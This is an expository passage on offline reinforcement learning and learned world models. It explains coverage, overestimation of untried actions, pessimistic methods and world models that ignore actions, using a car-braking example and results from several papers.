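Yu also works out how much this ignorance can cost. *Regret* is the difference between the reward of the best available policy and the reward the learner gets. Suppose that gentle braking on ice always earns 1/2, while hard braking earns 1 in the safe world and 0 in the skidding world. A learner that brakes hard with probability $p$ has a regret of

$$\frac{1-p}{2} \text{ in the safe world} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{p}{2} \text{ in the skidding world}$$

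Since the recordings are the same, $p$ has to be the same in both worlds. The two regrets add up to 1/2, so the larger is at least 1/4.

| Learner | Regret if hard braking is safe | Regret if the car skids | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the drivers ($p = 0$) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Tosses a coin ($p = 1/2$) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Always brakes hard ($p = 1$) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Tries hard braking once, then chooses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

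Tossing a coin is better than copying by this measure, but few carmakers would agree, because regret treats a missed improvement and an equally large loss as equally bad. The copier earns 1/2 in both worlds, as the drivers did, while the coin-tosser averages 3/4 in one and 1/4 in the other. A carmaker that cares more about avoiding crashes than about stopping sooner has good reason to copy.

What the carmaker can't get from the recordings is a policy with zero regret in both worlds. A single trial, perhaps on a closed track, is enough to find one. (One trial settles the matter here because the outcome is certain in each world. If hard braking worked only some of the time, the carmaker would need more.)

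### Copying a driver and improving on one

If the untried action would make the car skid, the drivers were right to avoid it, and copying them has zero regret. But the copier also reproduces their judgement when it is poor. Yu shows that when the best policy earns $\Delta$ more than the demonstrator, it also earns $\Delta$ more than a perfect copy. A planner would gain all of $\Delta$ if it had an exact model of every state and action that the candidate policies could reach.

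A learner can sometimes improve on the drivers using only actions they tried. They braked both gently and hard on dry roads, so a learner can compare the results and choose the better option. It could also combine one driver's cornering with another's braking. Offline reinforcement learning tries to do this by using a fixed dataset, with no new trials, to learn a policy that maximises reward. The dataset has to include the state, action, reward and next state for each step. It also has to cover the actions the improved policy will use, though not every possible action.

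### Measuring coverage

*Single-policy concentrability* measures how well a dataset covers one target policy $\pi$:

$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d(s)\,\pi_D(a \mid s)}$$

The numerator is the share of steps the target policy would spend taking action $a$ in state $s$, usually with later steps counting for less. The denominator is that state-action pair's share of the data. If the target policy spends 0.2 of its steps on a pair that makes up 0.002 of the data, the ratio is 100. If the pair never occurs in the data, either because the demonstrators never reached the state or because they never took the action there, the ratio is 0.2 divided by 0, which counts as infinite.

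If the shares in the braking example's table are the true probabilities, the drivers' own policy has a coefficient of 1. A policy that always brakes hard on dry roads and gently on ice has a coefficient of 5, because hard braking on dry roads would make up half of its events but makes up only a tenth of the recorded ones. Any policy that ever brakes hard on ice has an infinite coefficient.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, used this coefficient to connect copying with offline reinforcement learning. Let $C^*$ be its value for the best policy. It equals 1 if the demonstrators were already optimal, and it grows as their behaviour moves away from the best policy. For a choice among actions in a single state, they gave an algorithm whose expected shortfall from the best action is at most of order

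$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*}{N}}$$

with $N$ recordings, leaving out logarithms. Ignoring constants too, a shortfall of 0.1 takes about 100 recordings when $C^* = 1$ and 10,000 when $C^* = 100$.

With several states, but still one decision in each episode, the bound becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{|S|(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{|S|}{N}$$

The second term comes from states in which the recordings never include the best action. The first term disappears when the demonstrators are optimal, leaving the faster $1/N$ rate. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this bound in the worst case, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. They also proved that their algorithm achieves the $1/N$ rate on nearly optimal data in tasks with many steps.

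Copying can still be the better choice. If the demonstrators chose the best action more than half the time in a single state, a learner can pick the most common action, and its expected shortfall falls exponentially with the number of recordings, $N$. When the best action has an 80% share, the bound on this shortfall for 50 recordings is about 0.00001. If the best action has less than half the share, this method can fail completely, while the bound of order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ still holds.

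Older theory generally required a finite concentrability coefficient for every policy the learner might consider, so the data had to cover every action in every reachable state, including plainly foolish actions. Few collections of demonstrations come close. Single-policy concentrability requires good coverage only of the policy the learner is trying to match, which doesn't have to be the best one. Rashidinejad and colleagues showed that, in problems with a single state, their algorithm does nearly as well as any action the data covers.

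### Good coverage can still be insufficient

These bounds grow with the number of states, which is a problem for a robot with a camera because it almost never sees the same image twice. Such a learner has to generalise using a *function class*, a set of candidate functions that assign a value to each state and action. A neural network with adjustable weights defines one such class. It seems reasonable to hope that good coverage and a class containing the right function would be enough, however many states there are.

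Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a family of problems with two actions, a coefficient of at most 16 for every policy, and a function class with only two members that contained the correct values for every policy. They proved that any algorithm still needs at least on the order of $|S|^{1/3}$ samples, where $|S|$ is the number of states, to avoid a large shortfall in some of these problems. With $10^{15}$ states, that is around 100,000 samples, ignoring constants, and there are vastly more possible images than that.

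Unlike with the empty cell on ice, unlimited data would settle the matter here if there are finitely many states and actions, but the amount needed may be out of reach. The dataset includes states that no policy can reach from the start, and these create misleading correlations with the states that matter. A second result covers data generated by running policies, which, like real demonstrations, contains only reachable states. The number of samples must then grow either with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the effective length of the task.

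A stronger condition on the function class, *completeness*, removes the obstacle. It requires that whenever the learner takes a function in the class and calculates the values it implies one step earlier, the result is also in the class. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard method that succeeds given completeness and coverage of all policies, using a number of samples that doesn't depend on the number of states. However, adding a single function to a class can break completeness, so a larger network isn't automatically safer.

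### How value learning overrates untried actions

The two-worlds argument shows that a learner can't know the value of an untried action. In practice, many algorithms make a more specific mistake and overestimate it. They learn $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with rewards further in the future multiplied by more factors of a discount $\gamma$ below 1. For a recorded step with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, Q-learning moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

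$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the danger to the maximum over $a'$, which includes actions that the recordings lack. On an icy road, the error develops as follows:

1. A recorded driver coasts towards a junction and reaches an icy stretch. To calculate the target for coasting, the algorithm needs the value of the best action on the ice, so it includes an estimate for hard braking.
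2. The network has no examples of hard braking on ice and extrapolates. The estimate may be too high or too low.
3. Taking the maximum favours estimates that are too high. If this one exceeds the estimate for gentle braking, it goes into the target.
4. Training then raises the value of coasting, which is a recorded action, and later passes the error on to whatever came before it.
5. The policy learns to choose the actions with the highest estimates, so it brakes hard on ice. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it would now try this, skid and lower the estimate. With a fixed dataset, the error stays.

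This can happen even if the errors average zero. Suppose ten actions are all worth 5, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 6.5 on average. If every step added another error of about 1.5, the excess could build up to about 150 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, demonstrated the effect on a simulated hopping robot. In one experiment, they trained two agents simultaneously with the same algorithm and data, but only one controlled the robot. The other agent, which couldn't test its own estimates, did much worse in every run. In another experiment, they gave an agent a million steps recorded from an expert. It soon began choosing actions the expert wouldn't have taken, and its value estimates grew out of control.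 It failed to learn the task, although an agent that only copied the expert would have had little trouble with the same recordings.

Many networks extrapolate in roughly a straight line beyond their data, which makes the problem worse. If drivers on ice pressed the brake pedal between 10% and 30% of the way, and pressing harder within that range shortened the stop, the network may predict that pressing it to the floor is best.

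*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports that, in four standard datasets, the recorded actions averaged 0.62 to 0.84 of the maximum possible size, while the actions with the highest estimated values averaged 0.95 to 0.99. The value function was trained only on recorded actions, without taking a maximum over actions in the training target, so the highest estimates fell on extreme actions even before errors could feed back into training. These estimates had very little data behind them, though an extreme action isn't necessarily a bad one.

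Giving some recordings more weight can help with rare states, but not with actions the demonstrators never tried, because there are no recordings of those actions to weight. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) points out that reweighting can't reconstruct absent state-action pairs.

### Staying near the data and assuming the worst

According to *SMAC* (2026), most remedies keep the policy close to the recorded actions, keep untried actions out of the training target, or lower the estimates for untried actions. The last approach is known as *pessimism*.

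Fujimoto and colleagues proposed a method that keeps the learner's actions close to those in the data. A generative model learns which actions the demonstrators tended to take in each state and generates several similar candidates. A second network can adjust these slightly, and the learner picks the one with the highest estimated value. On ice, every candidate would be some form of gentle braking, so an inflated estimate for hard braking would not affect the choice. For problems with finitely many states and deterministic dynamics, they proved that a simple version of the method does at least as well as the demonstrators from any recorded state.

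Rashidinejad and colleagues use pessimism. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, their algorithm for a single state subtracts a penalty from each action's average reward:

$$\hat r(a) - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|A|/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

Here $\hat r(a)$ is the average, $N(a)$ is the number of recordings of the action, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\delta$ sets how cautious the algorithm is. An untried action gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1. The algorithm chooses the action with the highest score.

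Suppose the reward is 1 for stopping in time and 0 otherwise. The next table applies the formula separately to each road surface, with $\delta = 0.05$ and invented success rates. The last column assumes ten times as many recordings with the same proportions.

| Road and braking | Recordings | Success rate | Score | Score with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, gentle | 40 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
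| Dry, hard | 10 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Ice, gentle | 50 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Ice, hard | 0 | Unknown | −1 | −1 |

On dry roads, the algorithm first chooses gentle braking, because ten recordings aren't enough to trust the higher success rate of hard braking. With more data, it switches to hard braking. On ice, it keeps choosing gentle braking however much data the carmaker adds.

Without the penalty, a learner can choose badly even from excellent data. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider a best action that always earns 1/2 and several worse ones that earn 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. If one of the worse actions appears only once in the data and earns 1 that time, it has the highest average. They prove that choosing the action with the highest average can cause a large expected shortfall even when the best action makes up more than 90% of the recordings.

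Neural networks don't keep a count for each action, so they need a different kind of penalty. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added this term to the usual training loss:

$$\alpha \left( \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}[Q(s,a)] \right)$$

The first part lowers the estimated values of actions that the current policy favours, and the second raises those of recorded actions. If the policy starts to favour hard braking on ice, training lowers that action's estimated value. They proved that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. Their derivation assumes, for simplicity, that every action has some recordings in each recorded state. The size of the reduction for an untried action therefore depends on $\alpha$ and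 the network's design, not on evidence about the action itself.

The method often earned two to five times as much reward as earlier ones. It was also the only offline method tested that could beat plain behaviour cloning on several realistic datasets of human behaviour. The others did no better than cloning on those datasets, even though they also had the rewards to learn from.

### The price of caution

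The two-worlds argument also applies to a pessimistic learner. On ice, the pessimistic learner brakes gently, just as the copier does, and has the same worst-case regret of 1/2. If hard braking is the best action, $C^*$ is infinite and the bound on the shortfall from the best policy gives the carmaker no information. The learner may match the best policy that the data covers and still miss a much better one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that pessimistic policies avoid poorly covered regions even where the true value might be high.

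A learner that assumes untried actions are bad loses nothing when experienced drivers avoid an action because it's dangerous. But if they avoid it out of habit, or because their instructors learned on older cars, the learner will keep the habit indefinitely.

Some methods relax the restriction a little. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which limited, controlled extrapolation beyond the dataset improved results. If the recordings stop at 30% braking, pressing the brake 32% of the way is unlikely to change the outcome abruptly, although on ice it could if the tyres are close to losing their grip. Pressing it to the floor goes much further beyond the recordings, and the carmaker would need a sound physical model of the brakes or a test on ice before building that into an emergency-braking system.

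## Learned environment models that predict habits instead of the effects of actions

A carmaker without an icy test track could train a dynamics model on its recordings and use it to compare ways of braking. An engineer can enter any action, such as hard braking, and get a prediction, but the prediction may not depend on the action. Where drivers nearly always do the same thing, a model can ignore the action and still have a low loss by learning what usually happens next. Every way of braking would then appear to work equally well.

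### When the state gives the action away

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, describe the extreme case, in which the state completely determines the expert's action. Let $\pi_E(s)$ be that action and $T(s,a)$ the true next state. The predictor

$$\hat T(s,a) = T\bigl(s, \pi_E(s)\bigr)$$

is correct on every recording, although $a$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side. It is just as accurate on held-out recordings of the same expert, so the usual test of a trained model can't expose it.

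Most demonstrators vary their actions a little, and then a model gains something by using the action input. With unlimited data and the logarithmic loss, the average gain is

$$I(A; S' \mid S) \le H(A \mid S)$$

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action improves a prediction of the next state when the current state is already known. It can't exceed the entropy on the right, which measures how unpredictable the action is in a given state. If drivers brake hard in 20% of dry-road events, a model can gain at most 0.50 from knowing the action. At 2%, the limit would be 0.10, and on ice, where drivers always brake gently, it is zero. A model that predicts video also has to predict the road, the sky and the other traffic, so an improvement this small may have little influence on its training.

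Planning is different because a planner tries out actions that the demonstrators rarely chose. Yu proves that a predictor without the candidate action as an input can't eliminate its error when the actions being compared lead to different outcomes. Ignoring the action can therefore add very little to a model's error in training but a lot when the model is used for planning.

### A linear example

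Take a system with a single number $z$ as its state and a single number $u$ as the action. The truth is

$$z' = z + 0.5u$$

and the demonstrator always plays $u = -z$. Every recording then satisfies $z' = 0.5z$. A model that ignores the action and predicts $0.5z$ fits the recordings as well as the true equation does. At $z = 1$ and $u = 1$, however, the true next state is 1.5 and the model predicts 0.5.

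These are two of infinitely many candidates. Any model $z' = \alpha z + \beta u$ with $\alpha - \beta = 0.5$ fits perfectly, and at $z = u = 1$ it predicts $0.5 + 2\beta$, which could be any number. The table compares three of these models. In the last two columns, a planner starts at $z = 1$ and uses the model to choose an action that should bring the state to 0.

| Model | Prediction at $z=1$, $u=-1$ (recorded) | Prediction at $z=1$, $u=1$ (new) | Action the planner chooses | Where the system ends up |
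|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z + 0.5u$ (true) | 0.5 | 1.5 | −2 | 0 |
| $0.5z$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | None is better than another | Depends on an arbitrary choice |
| $0.25z - 0.25u$ | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

Gradient descent on the squared error finds the third model if both weights start at zero, because that model has the smallest weights that fit the data. It uses the action input but has the wrong sign for the action's effect, so the planner pushes the system further from the goal.

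All three models would fit more recordings of the same demonstrator equally well, but a small random departure from its usual action distinguishes them. If the demonstrator once takes the action $-0.8$ instead of $-1$ at $z = 1$, the next state is 0.6, while the second model still predicts 0.5 and the third predicts 0.45. Changing the action by 0.2 changed the next state by 0.1, so $\beta$ must be 0.5, and $\alpha$ must then be 1.

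Real outcomes include disturbances, so one departure usually isn't enough. Suppose the demonstrator plays $u = -z + e$, where $e$ is random with standard deviation $\sigma$, and an unrelated disturbance with standard deviation $\omega$ affects the next state. After $n$ steps, the standard error of the estimate of $\beta$ is about

$$\frac{\omega}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}$$

With $\omega = 0.1$, reducing this to 0.05 takes about 400 steps if $\sigma = 0.1$ and 40,000 if $\sigma = 0.01$.

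### A theorem on variation in the action

A robot with a camera has a further problem, since it has to work out the state from images. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, analyse both problems together. In their setting, the true state follows

$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t + \xi_t$$

where $A$ and $B$ are matrices and $\xi_t$ is random noise. States, actions and noise all have Gaussian distributions. The learner receives an unknown nonlinear transformation of $z_t$ that loses no information. It trains an encoder, which turns each observation into a representation, and a predictor, which takes the current representation and the action and predicts the next representation. Their theorem has two main conditions:

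$$\lambda_{\min}(R) - \lambda_{\max}(R)^2 > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \rho = \lambda_{\min}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Cov}(a \mid z)]\bigr) > 0$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are a matrix's smallest and largest eigenvalues, and $R$ is the covariance of $Az_t + Ba_t$, the predictable part of the next state. The first condition makes the true state easier to predict than any nonlinear distortion of it, so the encoder finds the right coordinates. The second requires the actions to vary in every direction even when the state is fixed. If both hold, every model that reaches the minimum loss with unlimited data recovers the state and the average effect of every action, up to a rotation or reflection of the coordinates.

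The second condition concerns how much the actions vary *given the state*. In the linear example, the actions range as widely as $z$ does, so a histogram of them would show no problem, but $\rho$ is zero. When the demonstrator follows a fixed rule $a = Kz$, the data determine only the sum $A + BK$. With $A = 1$, $B = 0.5$ and $K = -1$, that sum is the 0.5 in the recordings.

A positive $\rho$ is enough in principle, but a small one can still allow large errors on actions more varied than the demonstrator's. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any small $\delta$, some predictor has an excess loss of $\delta$ on the demonstrator's actions and an error of $\delta/\rho$ on more varied ones. These varied actions have the same average in each state and a variance of 1 in each direction. If the demonstrator's random variation has standard deviation $\sigma$, then $\rho = \sigma^2$. In the linear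 example with $\sigma = 0.1$, the model that ignores the action has an excess loss of 0.0025 on the recordings and 0.25 on the varied actions, 100 times as much. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but training may find a better one.

To see what training does find, Zhang and colleagues simulated systems of this kind with four nonlinear observation maps, varying $\sigma$ while keeping the overall spread of actions the same. At $\sigma = 0$, the trained models accurately predicted the results of the demonstrator's own actions but made large errors on other actions, and their estimates of $A$ and $B$ were wrong. These errors shrank as $\sigma$ grew. The researchers then had a planner use each model to choose the action sequence with the best predicted result from the same set of candidates. When $\sigma$ was small, the chosen sequences often ended far from the goal. When it was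 large, their average distance from the goal was close to zero.

In a separate experiment that varied the first condition, accuracy changed smoothly as the system crossed the threshold, so the condition is sufficient but probably stricter than necessary. The assumption of linear dynamics is a bigger limitation, because a robot's hand has no effect on a cup until they touch, and no single matrix $B$ can describe that.

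### Familiar states and actions in new combinations

*AnyGoal* tests systems with this kind of contact. Nam and colleagues built eight new tasks from four standard simulated ones by changing the goal and keeping the physics the same. In one original task, the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, and an expert who is far from the block nearly always moves towards it. In one of the new tasks, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block. All the positions and movements it needs occur in the training data, but the expert rarely combined them as this task requires.

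They checked this by requiring that, for each factor, such as the agent's position or the block's angle, at least 95% of the values in the new task fall where the training data were reasonably dense. They then measured how rare the complete combinations of state and action were. A predictor that ignores actions can't pass a test like this in general, because it gives the same answer for two actions with different outcomes and so must be wrong about at least one.

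Nam and colleagues also measured directly how much a model's internal representation $\phi$ changes with the action:

$$S(s) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}} \bigl\lVert \phi(s,a) - \phi(s,a') \bigr\rVert$$

Here $a$ is the recorded action and $\mathcal{A}$ is a fixed set of alternatives, such as nine movements in different directions. In all four original environments, the score was lower where the goal strongly constrained the expert's behaviour, such as when the agent was approaching the block. We would expect this pattern from a model that partly predicts habits, but it isn't conclusive, because a low score can also be correct. For example, pushing against a wall has little effect in any direction that the wall blocks.

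A failure on the new tasks could come from the images instead of the dynamics, so Nam and colleagues also trained three predictors on the true state, given as numerical positions and angles. The next table gives the range across the three. The planning columns show the percentage of trials in which a planner using the predictor reached the goal. The last column is the short-term prediction error on the new task divided by the error on the original task.

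| Original task | New task | Contact with an object? | Planning success, original | Planning success, new | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross between two rooms | Follow a different route | No | 99–100 | 100 | 0.01–1.03 |
| Push a T-shaped block to a target | Avoid the block | No | 89–93 | 99–100 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Insert a peg | Move round the box without touching the peg | No | 71–74 | 81–92 | 0.08–1.5 |
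| Pick up and place a cube | Move and turn the empty gripper | No | 21–30 | 58–95 | 0.06–30 |
| Push a T-shaped block to a target | Lay the block across the target | Yes | 89–93 | 54–71 | 70–476 |
| Push a T-shaped block to a target | Push the block away from the target | Yes | 89–93 | 76–81 | 13–52 |
| Insert a peg | Pull the peg out | Yes | 71–74 | 17–25 | 3.6–54 |
| Pick up and place a cube | Grip the cube by opposite edges | Yes | 21–30 | 11–19 | 0.6–1,026 |

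For planning, the contrast is clean. Success held steady or rose in every task with free movement and fell in every task with contact. The prediction errors are messier. When the gripper moved freely, two of the three predictors had errors 14 and 30 times as large as on the original task, yet planning improved. A planner only needs to find one sequence of actions that works, and there are many ways to move through empty space. Turning a block to a particular angle leaves far fewer. (The ratio of 0.6 in the last row isn't a success either. That predictor's error on the original cube task was already about a thousand times as large as the others'.)

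All the predictors trained only on the original tasks, so this comparison cannot rule out that some of the drop came from the new tasks being harder, even for a model with plenty of suitable data. Pulling out a peg and moving round it also differ in ways other than how novel their combinations are.

Models that worked from images had additional trouble. LeWorldModel reached the goal in 85% of trials when pushing the block but 27% when avoiding it, although predictors given the true state almost never failed at avoiding it. Familiar positions in new combinations produce unfamiliar images, which the encoder may encode incorrectly. A related model, Sensorimotor World Model, also trains its encoder to keep enough information to recover the action between two successive observations. It scored 85% on both tasks but only 32% when it had to lay the block across the target. Preserving information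 about actions seems to have helped with free movement without resolving the difficulty with contact.

### Robot world models given unusual commands

Engineers increasingly use video-generating world models as simulators for training robot policies. A policy that is still learning will choose actions no expert would, so the simulator has to be right about those too. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, tested this with 1,750 action sequences on 50 simulated two-armed tasks. Some sequences repeated an expert's demonstration. The rest were of four kinds:

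- an expert's actions from a different starting state;
- an expert's actions with small changes;
- actions chosen by a trained policy;
- actions drawn from the whole range the robot could carry out.

For each sequence, a physics simulator ran the same actions to produce the true outcome, including failures. The path of the robot's hands in the generated video was then compared with the true path. A video that became incoherent, for example because an arm blurred or vanished, received a fixed penalty.

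Six models trained on expert demonstrations all did worse on the unusual sequences. Their error rose by 0.022 to 0.048 metres with the penalty and by 0.010 to 0.035 metres without it. The share of videos that fell apart rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Some of the remaining videos looked plausible but showed the robot making a movement that nobody had commanded. This error is more dangerous because a person checking the video might not notice it.

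Chen and colleagues then trained the same six models on a broader mixture of expert and non-expert actions, with the same number of updates. The error across all 1,750 sequences fell in every model, by 19% to 48%. Since the architectures hadn't changed, this is good evidence that narrow action data caused a substantial part of the problem.

The paper's own model was trained with an added objective that penalizes ignoring actions. Using pairs of recordings that begin with the same observation and continue with different actions, the objective trains the model to match the difference between the two outcomes. A model that ignores the action always predicts a difference of zero, so it can no longer get a low loss. On ten tasks, broader data reduced the error from 0.0352 to 0.0264, and this objective reduced it further, to 0.0214. Collecting the pairs requires returning to the same starting point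 and trying a different action, which is easy in a simulator but laborious with a real robot.

Better predictions also seem to have helped the policies. Chen and colleagues used their full model to improve policies for four tasks on real robots, and the final success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points higher than with an earlier model trained on expert data. Each rate came from 25 trials. The two world models differed in design as well as in data, so the gain can't be attributed to the broader range of actions alone.

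### Finding the gaps and filling them

Giving a model the wrong actions tests whether its predictions depend on them. Hansen and Wang shuffled the actions among recordings and divided the resulting prediction error by the error with the correct actions. A ratio near 1 means the actions make little difference to the prediction. Hansen and Wang counted the actions as ignored when the ratio was below 1.1.

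That test needs recordings of what really happened. For use while a model is running, Hansen and Wang developed three warning signals that need no such recordings:

- how much a predicted frame changes when the model converts it to an image and encodes it again;
- how much the prediction moves between successive steps of its generation;
- how much predictions differ when only the random noise differs.

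Busy scenes raise all three signals, so each signal was divided by the amount of movement in the scene. On 9,000 held-out sequences, higher signals went with worse predictions, with a correlation of about 0.80 for each signal. The signals were also tested on picking out tasks with ignored actions, using a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. They scored 0.87 to 0.89, compared with 0.60 for the number of frames available for each task and 0.80 for the amount of movement in the scene, so their advantage over movement alone is modest. Agreement among repeated predictions doesn't prove accuracy, since the model that ignores the action in the linear example gives the same wrong answer every time.

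Drawing training examples evenly from all tasks, which had reduced the model's errors overall, also made it more responsive to actions, raising the shuffling ratio by 0.29 on average. But this only changes how often existing recordings are used. To adapt the model to ten tasks it had never trained on, Hansen and Wang collected 50 new trajectories per task in several ways. One used a warning signal as a measure of curiosity, so that the agent sought out situations where the model was probably wrong. The planning scores below run from 0 to 1, and choosing actions at random scored 0.118.

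| Additional data | Shuffling ratio | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 0.276 |
| No action at all | 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 2.42 | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | 2.34 | 0.390 |

Training on random actions made the model far more responsive to its action input but made planning worse. A random policy seldom reaches states that matter for the task, so the model probably learned what actions do in irrelevant states. Expert data did as well as human play, because the planner also had to operate near the expert's path. Action variation is most useful in the states that a good plan passes through. The scores come from only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences may be noise.

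Similar results appear in text environments, where an agent types commands and reads what happens. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict the environment's replies in SciWorld, a simulated world of science tasks. They trained one version on 4,000 runs by a single agent, GPT-4o, and another on 1,000 runs from each of four agents. They let other agents act inside the trained model, replayed the same commands in the real environment, and divided the success rate of the replayed commands by the agent's success rate when it acted in the real environment directly. A ratio of 1 means the commands chosen inside the model worked as well as direct interaction.

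For four agents that had supplied no training data, the average ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91. GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81, but GPT-4.1's stayed at 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.92 to 0.82. GPT-4o-mini rarely succeeded, so its large gain in the ratio reflects a rise in its success rate on replay from only 6% to 10%. Among the agents that did supply data, the average ratio fell from 0.81 to 0.79. Mixing agents probably helps most with an agent whose habits differ from those in the original data.

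### Do large models generalise anyway?

Many models work well even though nobody has recorded every action in every state. A defender of large models can reasonably object that a learner doesn't need to see every combination of state and action if it has learned how the parts work. For example, a driver who has learned to brake with the radio off can also brake with it on.

Nam and colleagues state a condition under which this reasoning is valid. Divide the state into factors, such as the position of a hand and the angle of a block, and suppose that each factor's next value depends on only a few inputs:

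$$s'_k = T_{k,r}(x_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the small set of state and action variables that matter for factor $k$, and $r$ is the current regime, such as free movement or contact. A new situation can then be unfamiliar as a whole while every $x_k$ lies within its own training range. If the learner has the correct rule for each factor to within an error $\varepsilon_k$, its total error in the new situation is at most

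$$\sqrt{\sum_k \varepsilon_k^2}$$

and it hasn't had to extrapolate at all. The saving can be enormous. With five state factors and one action, each taking ten values, there are a million combinations. If each factor's next value depends on just two of these variables, the learner needs to cover only five sets of 100 pairs.

The condition also explains why contact is hard to predict. When a hand moves through the air, its next position depends on its current position and the command. When it pushes a block, the block's next angle depends on its current angle, where the hand touches it, the direction of the push and perhaps the friction underneath. More variables affect the outcome, and expert recordings cover a smaller share of their combinations.

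The condition also doesn't remove the original problem, because the learner has to identify each rule correctly before it can reuse it. In the linear example, the next state depends on both $z$ and $u$, and the demonstrator never varied one without the other. The pair $z = 1$, $u = 1$ lies outside the recorded range of the relevant inputs, so the condition fails. Assuming that the system is linear doesn't help either, since every model in the table was linear. It would help if the data included some random variation in $u$, because linearity would let the learner extend what it learned from small departures to large ones.

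Broad pretraining is another way to go beyond the demonstrations. Two worlds that would produce identical demonstrations are indistinguishable to a learner only if they also fit the rest of its data equally well, so recordings from elsewhere may rule one out. If other drivers have braked hard on ice in similar cars, a model trained on their data has some evidence about what would happen in this car.

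There is evidence that this works to some extent. Before any training on the ten new tasks, Hansen and Wang's model scored 0.276 in planning, more than twice the score of random actions. Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no special training, predicted SciWorld's exact reply 57% of the time, and 73% after seeing three examples. Newer models may well do better. But a much smaller model with 7 billion parameters got 98.6% right after training on recorded interactions, so general knowledge didn't replace data from the environment. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, agents in types of room absent from the training data also succeeded about as often inside the trained models as in the real environment.

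Pretraining seems to improve perception more reliably than it improves predictions of the effects of actions. Hansen and Wang's own image encoder, trained on 200 tasks, reconstructed images with a quality of about 17 decibels on new tasks and 38 on familiar ones. The best encoder trained on a much larger collection of images and video reached about 36.5 on both. But in the robot tests by Chen and colleagues, all six models had trained on data from robots or other physical agents, and they still did worse on unusual actions. Giving the team's own model about 1,000 extra hours of robot data before its main training only reduced its error from 0.0234 to 0.0228.

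That gain is small compared with the gain from a broader range of actions, possibly because large robot datasets also consist mainly of recordings of competent people completing tasks. They add new rooms and objects but few bad decisions. Similarly, pretraining on a million hours of careful winter driving would make the carmaker's model very good at predicting careful winter driving, but would teach it little about the effects of careless driving.

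### Predicting a future and then choosing an action

Some robot policies, known as world-action models, predict the next few seconds of video, or a compressed version of it, and then infer which action would lead there. Yu proves that under ideal conditions this produces exactly the same behaviour as direct copying, even though it looks like planning.

Let $h$ be the information available to the policy, $y$ a future and $a$ an action. Training on demonstrations teaches the model how often each future followed $h$, and which action accompanied each future. Sampling a future and then an action gives

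$$\sum_y p(y \mid h)\, p(a \mid h, y) = p(a \mid h)$$

The right-hand side is the demonstrators' own probability of choosing $a$, which is also what behaviour cloning learns.

Suppose that on dry roads, hard braking always stops the car before a crossing and gentle braking does so a quarter of the time. The drivers brake hard in 20% of events, so they stop in time in $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 40\%$ of them. Half of those stops involve hard braking, and none of the failures do. A world-action model therefore predicts stopping in time in 40% of events and brakes hard in half of those, so it brakes hard in 20% of events, as the drivers did.

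The result assumes that both kinds of policy have the same inputs and recordings, that each can represent the right probabilities and trains perfectly, and that the world-action model samples futures according to its predicted probabilities. Predicting the future may still be useful in practice, because it lets a robot learn from video and may help it reach the demonstrators' level of skill with fewer demonstrations. Yu claims only that predicting the future doesn't change what the policy is learning to do.

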